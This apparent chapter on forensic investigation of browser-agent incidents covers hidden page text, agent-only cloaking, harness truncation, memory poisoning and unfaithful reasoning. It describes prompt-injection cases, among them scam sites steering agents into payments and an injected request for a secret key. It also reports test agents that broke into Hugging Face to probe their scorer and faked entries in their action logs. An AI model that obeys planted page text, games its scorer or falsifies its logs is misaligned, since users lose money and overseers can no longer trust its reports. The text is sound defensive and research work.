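If the page sets an element not to display, the browser draws neither it nor anything inside it, so the investigator has to check every enclosing element as well. Enclosing elements also affect opacity, because their values multiply. A block with an opacity of 0.2 inside a panel with an opacity of 0.2 has an effective opacity of 0.04. Xu and Wang require at least 0.05, so the block fails, although either value alone would pass.

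**Size and position.** The next test measures how much of the element is inside the window. For an element with left edge *x* and width *w*, in a window that runs from *L* to *R*, the visible width is

min(*x* + *w*, *R*) − max(*x*, *L*).

Suppose the window is 1,280 pixels wide and the block is 600 pixels wide, with its left edge 9,999 pixels to the left of the window. The block's right edge is then at −9,399, so the formula gives −9,399 − 0. This is negative, so no part of the block is on the screen. The same calculation works for height, and it also has to cover every enclosing box that cuts off its contents. Xu and Wang require the result to be at least 3 pixels in each direction.

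An element below the bottom of the window also fails this test, but a person could scroll down to it, whereas on an ordinary page nobody can scroll to something 9,999 pixels to the left. The investigator should record which position the element was in, because only the second suggests that someone meant to hide the text.

**Colour against background.** The usual measure of contrast, from the web's accessibility guidelines, is

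(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21, and the guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Grey letters with the value 250 on a white background score about 1.04. Xu and Wang drop text that scores below 1.08.

This test can give the wrong result because luminance doesn't measure hue. Pure red letters on a mid-grey background score almost exactly 1, yet most people can see them. The test also requires a single background colour, so it doesn't work on text over a photograph.

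An opaque layer on top of the text hides it even if the text passes every other visibility check. Browsers have a function that returns the topmost element at a given point, and the investigator can call it at several points across the block. The function skips elements that the page has set to ignore mouse events, so it can miss a picture that covers the text. It can also return a fully transparent layer when the text underneath is in plain view. Xu and Wang check text character by character. This matters for an account number, because a chat button could cover only the last two digits.

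These tests need the styles and positions from the moment of capture, so a saved DOM without its stylesheets isn't enough. Sites routinely hide closed menus, form hints and labels for blind users, so failing a test isn't evidence of an attack.

### Hiding each element in turn

Xu and Wang checked their rules with a pixel audit. They had a program explore the apps, and on each screen they hid the listed elements one at a time and compared screenshots. If hiding an element changes the image, the browser was drawing something there.

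The first audit covered 240 screens and 10,571 elements. Hiding 10 of the elements (0.095%) left the screenshot unchanged, and all 10 were in a weather app that wasn't part of the main study. Hiding another 79 (0.75%), all low-contrast text, changed it only faintly. A second audit, also of 240 screens, followed a fix to how the program names certain icons. This time, 3 elements (0.027%) made no difference to the image when hidden, and another 200 (1.81%) made only a slight one.

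So the list rarely included something that wasn't on the screen. The audit couldn't detect visible elements that the program had left out, because it only hid elements that were already on the list. To check for such omissions, one of the researchers compared 15 screens with their lists by eye and found no mistakes, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

An investigator can also use the method in reverse, to check a suspect block that counts as invisible under the rules. If the page still renders as it did in the session and hiding the block changes no pixels, the block almost certainly wasn't on the screen. This check doesn't need a threshold for opacity or contrast. The exception is text drawn twice in the same place, because hiding one copy reveals an identical one.

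Live pages need more care than simulated apps, which draw the same screen every time. Adverts and clocks change on a live page, so the investigator should first take several screenshots with nothing hidden to see how much the image changes by itself. The hidden block should also keep its space on the page, because otherwise everything below it moves up and the whole image changes.

### Agent-directed text on two scam sites

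Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live scam sites with hidden text for AI agents. On 6 July 2026, Mascellino (2026) covered the security company's findings in a news article with the same title.

The first site poses as documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text directs agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. One copy is in a block that the stylesheet places thousands of pixels to the left of the window, so the position test detects it. A similar message is in the page's JSON-LD, structured data that describes a page to search engines. The browser doesn't display JSON-LD and the accessibility tree omits it, but a text search of the raw response or the DOM will find it.

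The site also shows human visitors the same options for paying by card or cryptocurrency, so a request for payment was visible on the page as well as present in the two hidden places.

The second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden block near the bottom contains instructions for models to treat the fake site as the official one. The JSON-LD lists the real DeBank as the publisher, so an investigator can't rely on a site's own metadata to identify who runs it.

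Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse and make payments, set no spending limit and ran the agent in a sandbox without real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the second, the agent had to decide which addresses to trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake site when it also had the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was supplied alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

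Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, or any run with the hidden text removed. Its test shows that the first site can get some agents to send money, but not whether the off-screen block, the JSON-LD or the visible page caused them to do so. There is also no confirmed victim. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

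### Who put the element there

Many of the scripts that add content to a page come from advertisers, analytics companies and other third parties, but the browser treats everything they write into the page as belonging to the page's site. Iqbal gives the example of a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script created in a site's own document. In the DOM, it looks like any other button on the site.

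Iqbal built GENTREE, a page record that adds the missing information about which script created, inserted or changed each element. Before a page loads, the system inserts a monitoring script into every frame. The monitor wraps the browser functions that scripts use to make these changes. When a script calls one, the monitor reads the call stack, the browser's list of the functions currently running, to find which script made the call. It identifies that script by its owner, its address and a hash of its code.

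Some code has no address of its own, such as a script that another script generates. The monitor labels this code with the script that made it, so it can trace even a change that a timer makes ten seconds later. It also removes any address that a script declares for itself, so a script can't use a false address to have its changes attributed to another script. If the monitor can't identify which script made a change, it marks the change as unattributed and treats it as untrusted.

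In September 2026, Iqbal compared GENTREE with the browser's own attribution on the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, and GENTREE attributed 22.7%. Across all the pages, the browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements and 90.3% of those that accept typed text. An agent that fills in a form on one of these pages may therefore be typing into a third party's field.

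On 836 of the pages (65.8%), third-party scripts also modified elements that the site itself had created. This counts changes to an element's attributes or text, as well as adding an event listener, which is code that runs when someone clicks or types. An analytics script that only counts clicks on a button would qualify, so 65.8% is not the share of pages on which third-party scripts changed the site's text.

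The 58.7% figure is based on treating GENTREE's own attributions as correct, so it measures how much more the method finds, not how often its attributions are right. One known source of error is that GENTREE treats each registered domain as a separate party, although many companies keep their images and scripts on a second domain. When Iqbal planned ordinary user tasks on 1,091 of the pages, 112 of them involved a step on a "third-party" element, and in 22 of those the third party was the site's own second domain.

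The monitor has to run while the page loads, so an investigator can't create this record afterwards. It also runs with the same privileges as the page's scripts, so a hostile script could tamper with it. Iqbal suggests building the monitoring into the browser itself, where page scripts can't reach it.

In the payment case, even a perfect version of GENTREE would wrongly attribute the stranger's notice to the printer. The stranger posted it on the portal, but the printer's server stored it and sent it with the rest of the page. Iqbal notes a similar gap for comparison sites that use their own scripts to fetch other companies' text. To find the stranger, the investigator would need the portal's records of who posted what.

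### Text that differs from its drawing

On some sites in Han's tests, the DOM contained rarely used characters that only the site's own font draws as digits. On one site, these characters made up 3.5% of a line but contained the value the task asked for. If the printer's portal used such a font, searching the DOM for 9032 would find nothing, even though the number would be visible on the screen.

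An agent that works from screenshots gets the digits, while one that works from DOM text gets characters with no obvious meaning. Han's text-reading tool replaces each of these characters with a question mark and reports how many it replaced, which at least shows where the DOM text is unreliable.

A font could also draw an ordinary 4 as a 9. The number in the DOM would then differ from the one on the screen, with no strange characters to signal the substitution. If the archive kept the font files, the investigator can check by rendering the page with them, running text recognition on the image and comparing the result with the DOM text.

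The DOM has at most some alt text for words inside a picture, and the alt text may not match what the picture shows. Xu and Wang's program lists pictures without the words in them, and it skips text that a stylesheet generates and everything inside frames. Skipping generated text and frames didn't affect their tasks, because the apps barely use either. A program with the same gaps could miss a good deal on the open web, so an investigator should find out what a tool skips before treating its output as the full text of a page.

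### Saved pages

A saved page that keeps its scripts can still respond to clicks and key presses. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for accessibility problems in saved pages from 11 scholarly platforms by operating the controls and pressing keys. The agents found nine of ten keyboard problems that had been missed by both a rule-based checker and a model that received a screenshot and accessibility tree but couldn't interact with the page. An investigator should try the controls in a saved page as well as read its code, because some content only appears once a menu opens or a field gains focus.

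The saved file doesn't include the server's part of the page, however. Suppose the printer's server showed the notice only to customers who had an unpaid invoice. The file would contain the notice but not the rule that selected it, and the search box and inbox would no longer work. Opening the file offline is also safer, since its scripts may otherwise fetch current adverts and messages and mix them into the evidence.

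Revisiting the live site may not show what the agent saw, because sites are updated. By the time Han evaluated the agent, some of the benchmark's 100 public reference answers no longer matched the live sites. Some sites also treat automated visitors differently. Iqbal's crawler was blocked or given a bot challenge on 45 of 1,386 sites, and *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites earlier research in which using Selenium, a common automation tool, changed what websites served.

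Some of these differences are legitimate. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) announced a service that converts a page to Markdown, a plain-text format, when an AI system requests it. A person who opens the same address gets HTML. Hidden elements and layout may be lost in the conversion, so a copy from an ordinary browser does not reliably show what the agent received. The archive should include the request headers because they show which format the harness requested.

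### Pages that only agents receive

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors from the same address. Scammers have long used it to show search engines and security scanners a harmless page. A site can also show an investigator a harmless page and serve the harmful version only to agents.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five fictional job applicants. The server sent an improved résumé for one of them whenever the visitor's user-agent, the text a browser sends to identify itself, belonged to an AI tool. Atlas gave that applicant 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers instead supplied the résumés that human visitors would see, as local files, she got 26 and came last. The other four scores did not change, so the difference in her résumé probably caused the difference in her score.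 The improved résumé contained no instructions, so a search for injected commands would have found nothing.

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested the idea with an internal website that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents an instruction to provide a secret key from the user's computer. All three models that Zychlinski tried in the code editor Cursor (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro) complied. The models are old, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs.

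Both demonstrations used the researchers' own pages. They show that cloaking against agents works, but not how common it is on real sites, which Zychlinski lists as a question for future research. The fact that a page looks different a week later is not enough evidence to assume cloaking.

Copying the agent's user-agent may not be enough to get the agent's version of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) identifies agents partly from how they set up the encrypted connection, which happens before the server sends any content. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browser agents with 56 students on a test website. Its classifier detected all seven agents, and differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement were the most useful clues. Some agents pasted text where a person would type, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse towards it. A site can use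 such clues only after the visitor acts, so they could affect later pages but not the first one it serves.

The best way to test for cloaking is to visit the page with the same agent product, from the same kind of network, and with an ordinary browser at the same time. The agent and the browser each need several visits, because advertising and site experiments make pages vary anyway. If the suspect block appears in all ten agent visits and none of the ten ordinary ones, the site is almost certainly distinguishing between them. If the block never appears, the investigator has learned little, since the site's owner may have removed it or set the server to show it only once. The copy that the harness saved during the session is then the only evidence of what the site served.

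## What the model was actually given

A page copy from the harness can establish what the site served, but the harness converts, cuts and adds to the page before the model gets it. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes testing his home multi-agent system on 15 September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections, in which he had planted six instructions to AI assistants. The system's text extractor kept the words in the HTML without applying the stylesheet, and four of the six reached the model.

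This is one person's demonstration on his own system, but the page is useful for comparing records. Only the table's extracted text column shows his result. The other columns follow from how browsers normally treat such elements.

| Where the instruction was | Screenshot | Saved DOM | Saxton's extracted text | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Block set not to display | No | Yes | Yes | No |
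| White text on white | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alt text of an image | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investigator would find one instruction in the screenshot and six in the DOM, but the model received four. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would normally have received three, only two of which are among Saxton's four.

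In the extracted text, the hidden instructions looked the same as the collection days around them. An investigator would therefore need the DOM and its styles, not just the model input, to tell that a person could not have seen the instructions.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, one of them through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails or agents and found none. The instructions affected what the agents wrote, but not any action he checked for.

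### From the portal page to the model input

In the payment case, the printer's portal goes through a similar conversion at step 2. After extracting the text, the harness may filter it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a design that replaces sensitive tool output with a variable name. In that design, the tool's log would contain the full false notice, while the model would receive only the variable name.

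Next, the harness may shorten the text. The harness that Kadu and colleagues built for EnvOS sends the model at most 3,000 characters of page text at each step, along with the task, the page's address and title, a numbered list of elements, and the agent's recent actions and notes. If a long menu at the start of the portal's text pushed the notice's heading to character 2,950 and the account number to character 3,100, the page text sent to the model would include the heading but not the number.

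The 3,000-character cutoff depends on the order of the text, not on where it appears on the screen. A closed menu may take up one line of a screenshot and still use half of the limit, so a notice near the top of the image can be cut from the text. If the harness also sent the screenshot, the model could have read the number there, so the investigator has to check both the text and the screenshot before ruling the notice out.

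Text missing from a truncated log may still have been in the model's input. The EnvOS archive, for example, kept every prompt in full but only the first 300 characters of what the model's file-reading tool returned.

Besides resizing screenshots, the harness may drop old ones. According to Shah and Kathrotia, some agents replace earlier screenshots with written summaries, some compress them, and some keep them all on disk and put only a few back into the input. A complete folder of screenshots therefore doesn't show which ones the model had at step 5.

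### Seven browsers and what they pass on

Commercial browser agents differ considerably in what they send to the model. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compares seven of them. The paper is mainly about security, because an agent can get around the rule that normally stops one site from reading another's content, but its results also indicate which parts of a page each model receives.

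The researchers built test pages about a fictional Alice, with a different animal in each part. One page says she likes cats, and a frame embedded in it says she likes horses and, further down and out of view, that she doesn't like dogs. Another page has donkeys in a hidden element and fish below the visible area. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had access to the frame.

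They ran the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026, on the latest stable macOS versions. One successful attempt counted as access. When an agent failed, they tried at least three times in new chats before recording a "no". Every product could report text further down the main page, but the other results varied.

| Product | Embedded frames | Frame text scrolled out of view | Hidden elements |
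|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | – | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | – | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Only in frames from the same site | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | – | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | – | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose an advertisement in an embedded frame contains a false account number. A screenshot from Edge would show the advertisement, although Copilot probably never received it. Atlas in Agent Mode could receive it, but apparently only as part of an image, since the agent missed frame text that was scrolled out of sight. A search of the text sent to the model would then miss the account number. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen displayed as dots.

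Firefox is the easiest of these products to investigate. When the user clicks "Summarize page", the browser writes a prompt containing the page's title and text, and displays it in the chat. For the other products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to infer the input from the answers. An answer that mentions horses is good evidence that the model received the frame, but an answer that omits them is weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model may have received the text and not used it. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frame content in its summaries, but in the final tests it never did. The researchers suspect that its model still received the content but left it out.

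The products have probably changed since February. While the study was still under way, Chrome gained a mode that fills in forms. An investigator can reuse the public test pages but has to run them on the version in use at the time of the incident.

### Earlier pages and earlier sessions

Near the end of the study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for all the animals Alice likes. It listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages. The test page shows either pigs or cows depending on a cookie, but the list included both, so the answer probably combined separate visits. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also used chat history across tabs.

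Stored history can carry false information even without a planted instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of an agent that might recognise a phishing site as fake, but later take the site's false phone number for a bank from its history when the user asks how to contact the bank. They did not test this, but they did see Atlas confuse its sources. When they gave names to two tabs and asked about both, it sometimes answered with content from other pages it had visited.

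Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has long-term memory, and at step 2 it saves the printer's account number as ending in 9032. Nobody notices the fraud, and in April the agent pays the next invoice without opening the portal. By then the stranger may have deleted the notice. No page in the April session contains 9032 until the agent types it. The number is in the model's input as a memory entry, but its source is in the March session. An investigator needs a record that links the entry to the page it came from.

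Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering the current prompt doesn't repair such a failure, because the harmful entry is already in storage. It adds that an old summary can override newer evidence if the memory system ranks it higher. The investigator should therefore check which entries the harness retrieved as well as what the memory contained.

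Memory systems also rewrite what they store. The note "a notice on the portal gives a new account, 9032" may become "the printer's account is 9032", which keeps the number but omits the reason to doubt it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model dropped limits of this kind on how a claim could be used.

A summary can also change an action by leaving something out. Suppose the bookkeeper had told the agent to ask her before paying a new account, and the harness dropped that sentence when it shortened the history. The model input at step 5 would contain nothing suspicious, so the investigator would have to compare the input before and after the summary to find the missing instruction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summarising programs kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Some harnesses replace old material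 with a placeholder instead, which leaves a visible gap.

Even a complete copy of the text sent to the model can miss an influence. A model server may store intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache. If the harness returns to an earlier point in the session but the server keeps those results, deleted text can still affect the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was absent from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly where one server session stays open across the deletion, so an investigator can usually rule it out by checking how the model was hosted.

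To test whether better records help, Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated agent runs. A log of tool calls alone identified the step where the fault began in 16.7% of runs. Full records of each transfer's inputs and outputs raised the figure to 98.3%, and removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced it to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so 98.3% is probably optimistic for a real incident. The drop to 48.3% is more informative because it shows how much finding the fault depends on being able to follow a passage from one store to the next.

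### Pages served and screenshots delivered

In EnvOS, the web application logs each page it serves, and the harness separately logs the prompt, the request and the screenshot for each step. In all 48 insurance runs that Kadu and colleagues counted, the page text in the prompt matched the page the application had served.

It is less certain that the models received the screenshots. For the Claude models, the harness put the name of an image file in the prompt and told the model to open it. The logs show that Claude Opus 5 opened the file at all 357 of its steps, but they show Claude Sonnet 5 doing so at only 217 of 297. For the other 80 steps, the screenshot is in the archive and its name is in the prompt, but nothing confirms that the model received the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got each image directly in the request, so this uncertainty doesn't apply to it.

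Kadu and colleagues also had to decide what counts as delivery. In an earlier experiment, five runs received the text of a review panel but not its screenshot. The original rule required a screenshot and would not have counted those runs, but the team changed it to accept text or image after seeing the results. An investigator should record delivery separately for each channel, so that the finding doesn't depend on which rule is chosen.

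The archive still lacks the system prompt and tool definitions that Anthropic's command-line program sent to the model. Sonnet also requested tools other than the file reader 338 times, and nobody recorded whether those requests succeeded or what they returned.

Automated checks of such an archive can also fail to detect missing evidence. In one test, an outside AI agent deliberately corrupted 39 copies of run records. The EnvOS checks caught 25 and passed 12 as clean, while simple log checks caught 4. These figures are rough because Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected results across the whole test set. In a separate test, the validity rules as the code applied them passed two clinic records that were missing a delivery.

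### A clinic booking with three confirmation pages

The clinic experiment tested whether displayed content changes what an agent does. Claude Opus 5 had to use mail, a calendar and a booking portal to choose and confirm an appointment. The portal displayed a session's location, then changed it without notice when the agent went on to book, so the agent was working from an outdated value. The agent could reopen the original record at any time and had 48 actions to finish the task.

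Kadu and colleagues ran the same 16 tasks with three versions of the confirmation page. With nothing extra on the page, Opus succeeded on 0 of 16. With a reminder to check the location and a link to the record, it succeeded on 2. When the page also showed the current location, it succeeded on 15 and never completed a booking in the other run.

Thirteen tasks succeeded with the location but failed with only the reminder, and none went the other way. If each of those 13 had been equally likely to favour either page, the chance of such a one-sided result would be

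2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.00024.

The result remains significant after correcting for all twelve tests in the paper (p = 0.0029). The difference between the reminder and the plain page was too small to distinguish from chance, and the agent followed the link in only 1 of 16 runs.

Because the location changed in all three versions, the page's content is the best explanation for the difference. That content was ordinary and truthful, with no planted instruction. The experiment doesn't establish why it affected the agent. The displayed location may have stood out, contradicted what the agent remembered, or saved it the steps of looking up the record. The experiment also used a simulated workplace and ran each task once on each version.

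### From sixteen runs to one

If the reminder alone was enough for 2 of the 16 tasks, roughly 2 of the 15 successes with the location might have happened anyway. An investigator can't tell which two from the delivery log, because the log looks the same whether the displayed location was decisive or the agent would have checked the record without it. The evidence of influence comes from comparing versions of the page, and an investigator with one real incident starts with only one version.

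The insurance experiment shows how misleading a delivery record can be. The agent had to approve a claim for either the claimed amount minus the deductible or the policy's current limit, whichever was smaller. The limit changed after the agent first read it. In half of the paired runs, a panel displayed the current policy before the agent approved the claim.

Opus approved the right amount in 10 of 10 runs with the panel. In each run, an investigator would find the current limit in the model input and a matching decision. But Opus also succeeded in 10 of 10 runs without the panel, because it reopened the policy record every time. Its instructions were to use the limit "as it stands when you approve", which may have encouraged it to check.

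Sonnet succeeded in 1 of 10 runs without the panel and 9 of 10 with it. The difference is significant in its own planned test (p = 0.0078) but not after correcting for all twelve tests (p = 0.078). Gemini improved from 0 to 5 out of 10, just short of significance. The same panel, delivered in full, can therefore have a large effect on one agent and no visible effect on another.

Sometimes the value itself narrows the possible sources. In one of Sonnet's runs with the panel, the limit had fallen from 950 to 500, and Sonnet approved 500 without reopening the policy record. After the change, the panel was the only recorded place where it could have read the new limit, so the number very likely came from there. In eight other runs, Sonnet saw the panel and then reopened the record, which gave it two sources for the same number.

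Matching values can also miss an influence. In a run without the panel, Sonnet approved 2,240.59, the claim minus the deductible. The outdated policy page listed a limit of 3,575, which was too high to reduce the payment, but the current limit was 1,400. The page led to the wrong approval, even though 3,575 appears nowhere in the action.

In the eight runs where Sonnet reopened the record, the panel may have prompted it to check again, even if Sonnet then took the limit from the record. Without the panel, Sonnet reopened the record in only 1 of 10 runs.

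## The agent's own account of its reasons

In the insurance experiment, Sonnet reopened the policy record far more often when the panel was there, but the logs don't show why. The explanation might be in the reasoning text the agent writes before an action, its summary to the user at the end, or its answer if someone questions it later.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent writes at step 2: "The portal has a notice with new bank details. Company policy is to use the portal, so I'll note the account ending in 9032." The word "notice" suggests that the agent took the number from the visible notice rather than the hidden block that also contains 9032, and the mention of policy explains why it didn't use the invoice. This reasoning can also affect the action, because the model generates the action from all the text before it, including its own.

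An agent's reasoning text can quote an instruction or name a button, which the investigator can then search for. But a quotation is better evidence that the agent received the text than that the text influenced its decision. Saxton's system, for example, listed planted instructions without carrying them out.

At the end of the session, the agent might tell the bookkeeper that it paid €2,480 to the account on the printer's portal. This summary is often the user's only description of what happened, and it gives an investigator values and a claimed source to check. But the agent writes it after the payment, for someone who mainly wants to know the outcome, so it may leave out the conflict between the invoice and the portal.

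If the bookkeeper asks the next day why the agent chose that account, the model generates a new explanation from whatever the harness gives it now, which may be only the agent's one-line note. Asking "Was it the notice?" can also suggest the answer, because it puts the notice into the input. A later answer is the weakest of the three because it can't have affected the payment and may rest on less information than the agent had at the time. A useful control is to ask about a notice that never existed. If the agent accepts that explanation too, its answer about the real notice is weak evidence.

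### Early hint experiments

Researchers test whether stated reasons match actual causes by planting a cue and measuring its effect. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

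Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mention the hints that influence them. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a quiz is much simpler than a web session, but an investigator still has to allow for the possibility that a browser agent's reasoning leaves out page content that changed its decision.

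### Final answers and what was on the screen

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real websites with 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, and checks whether each final answer rests on something the agent had seen. For every task, people listed the information an agent would need to find on the site, which could come from any page. A question about a protection plan, for example, might require its price and whether it covers accidents.

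A separate model then graded each session from the saved screenshots, without revisiting the site. For each task, let *s* be 1 if the answer appears to complete the task, *e* be 1 if the required information was on the screen at some point, and *g* be 1 if what was on the screen supports the answer's main claims. Each is otherwise 0. The average of *s* is the ordinary success rate, and the average of *s* × *e* × *g* is the share of tasks with a successful and fully supported answer.

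| Agent | English: successful | English: fully supported | Korean: successful | Korean: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 27.3% |

Across both languages, Gemini's agent answered successfully in 83.2% of tasks and gave a fully supported answer in 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks, the answer looked successful although the required information had never been on the screen. In another 21.8%, the information was on the screen, but the answer claimed more than the information supported.

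In one session, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. But the agent had only reached a page of search results on loosely related subjects, and the statement did not appear on the screen. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model had reconstructed the answer from what it learned in training. An investigator who trusted the answer would search WebMD for a passage that influenced it, though none had.

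The grading seems fairly reliable. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini sessions that the grading model had marked as successful but missing required information, and all three agreed in 25 cases. However, the harness also gave the agents a text observation at each step, while the grading model used only screenshots, so some answers marked as unsupported may have been based on text that the screenshots didn't show.

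The opposite error is also possible, because an answer that matches the screen may still have come from the model's memory. EVIDENT tests only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning before a click matches what caused the click.

### Training for the click alone

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied individual clicks on 936 Android phone tasks, using an open model that writes a short thought and then taps the screen. They masked regions of each screenshot and measured how the probability of the thought and the click changed, to estimate which region the output depended on. They then checked whether that region overlapped the button or icon the model was supposed to tap.

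A version of the model trained to imitate correct examples clicked successfully in 84.61% of tests, and its overlap score, which measures the match between the target and the region that seemed to matter, was 0.8153. A version rewarded for successful clicks in the right format clicked successfully more often, in 87.69% of tests, but had a lower overlap score of 0.7692.

The difference is small. If the test set had 65 screens, which fits the reported figures, there were two more successful clicks and three fewer overlaps, and the number of successful clicks with the identified region outside the target rose from 4 to 8. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once and warn that overlap doesn't prove that the model relied on a region. A region outside the target can also be legitimate evidence, such as a label beside a checkbox.

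The method scores the thought and the click together, so it can't show whether the two agree. The imitation version's thoughts warrant caution because its training examples contained thoughts that a GPT model wrote. It could therefore have learned to write a sensible sentence about the right button that doesn't describe how it chose where to tap.

### The motive for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. The case shows how far reasoning text can support a conclusion about motive, although these were not browser agents.

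In the ExploitGym test, each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. They had an AI system trace a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts, and it found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases. This let the investigators compare what an agent told the others with what it had written in its reasoning.

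The agents might have wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Their AI system classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labeling 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. These groups overlap too much to show which motive was stronger. A separate classification identified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

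Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. The reasoning text showed that the agents had taken a mistaken belief from a document, which would have been hard to tell from their actions alone.

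The reasoning also helped expose false entries in the action log. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". In its next piece of reasoning, the agent describes the fake as a success. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning text to fool the scorer found none, although a similar search for faked commands had missed some known cases. When the reasoning and the action log disagree, an investigator shouldn't assume that the log is correct.

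Agents were less candid when writing for other people. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An investigator should treat an agent's summary for its user with the same caution.

Questioning the agents afterwards would have been difficult. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, and the investigators could not query it. Some agents had also lost part of their memory when the system they ran on reset. One agent found messages it had posted but did not remember sending, so it could not have explained from memory why it sent them.

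The investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. "Seemed primarily" is therefore about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The claim is about the agents as a group, and the evidence for any one agent's motive could be much weaker.

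### What a mention or a silence is worth

An agent may mention content that it doesn't act on, as OpenAI's agent often did with the sidebar item in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A mention is a good reason to investigate an item, but it doesn't prove that the item caused the action.

Silence is also weak evidence. Suppose the reasoning at step 2 doesn't mention the notice, and the investigator had thought it equally likely that the agent used the notice or didn't. Assume that the agent mentions 25% of the sources it uses, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and never mentions a source it doesn't use. The probability that it used the notice is then

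(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

If an agent mentions about 25% of the sources it uses, its silence about a source lowers the probability that it used that source only from 50% to 43%. If it mentioned 90%, the probability would fall to about 9%, but an investigator rarely knows the rate for a given agent. The rate may also change between models, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

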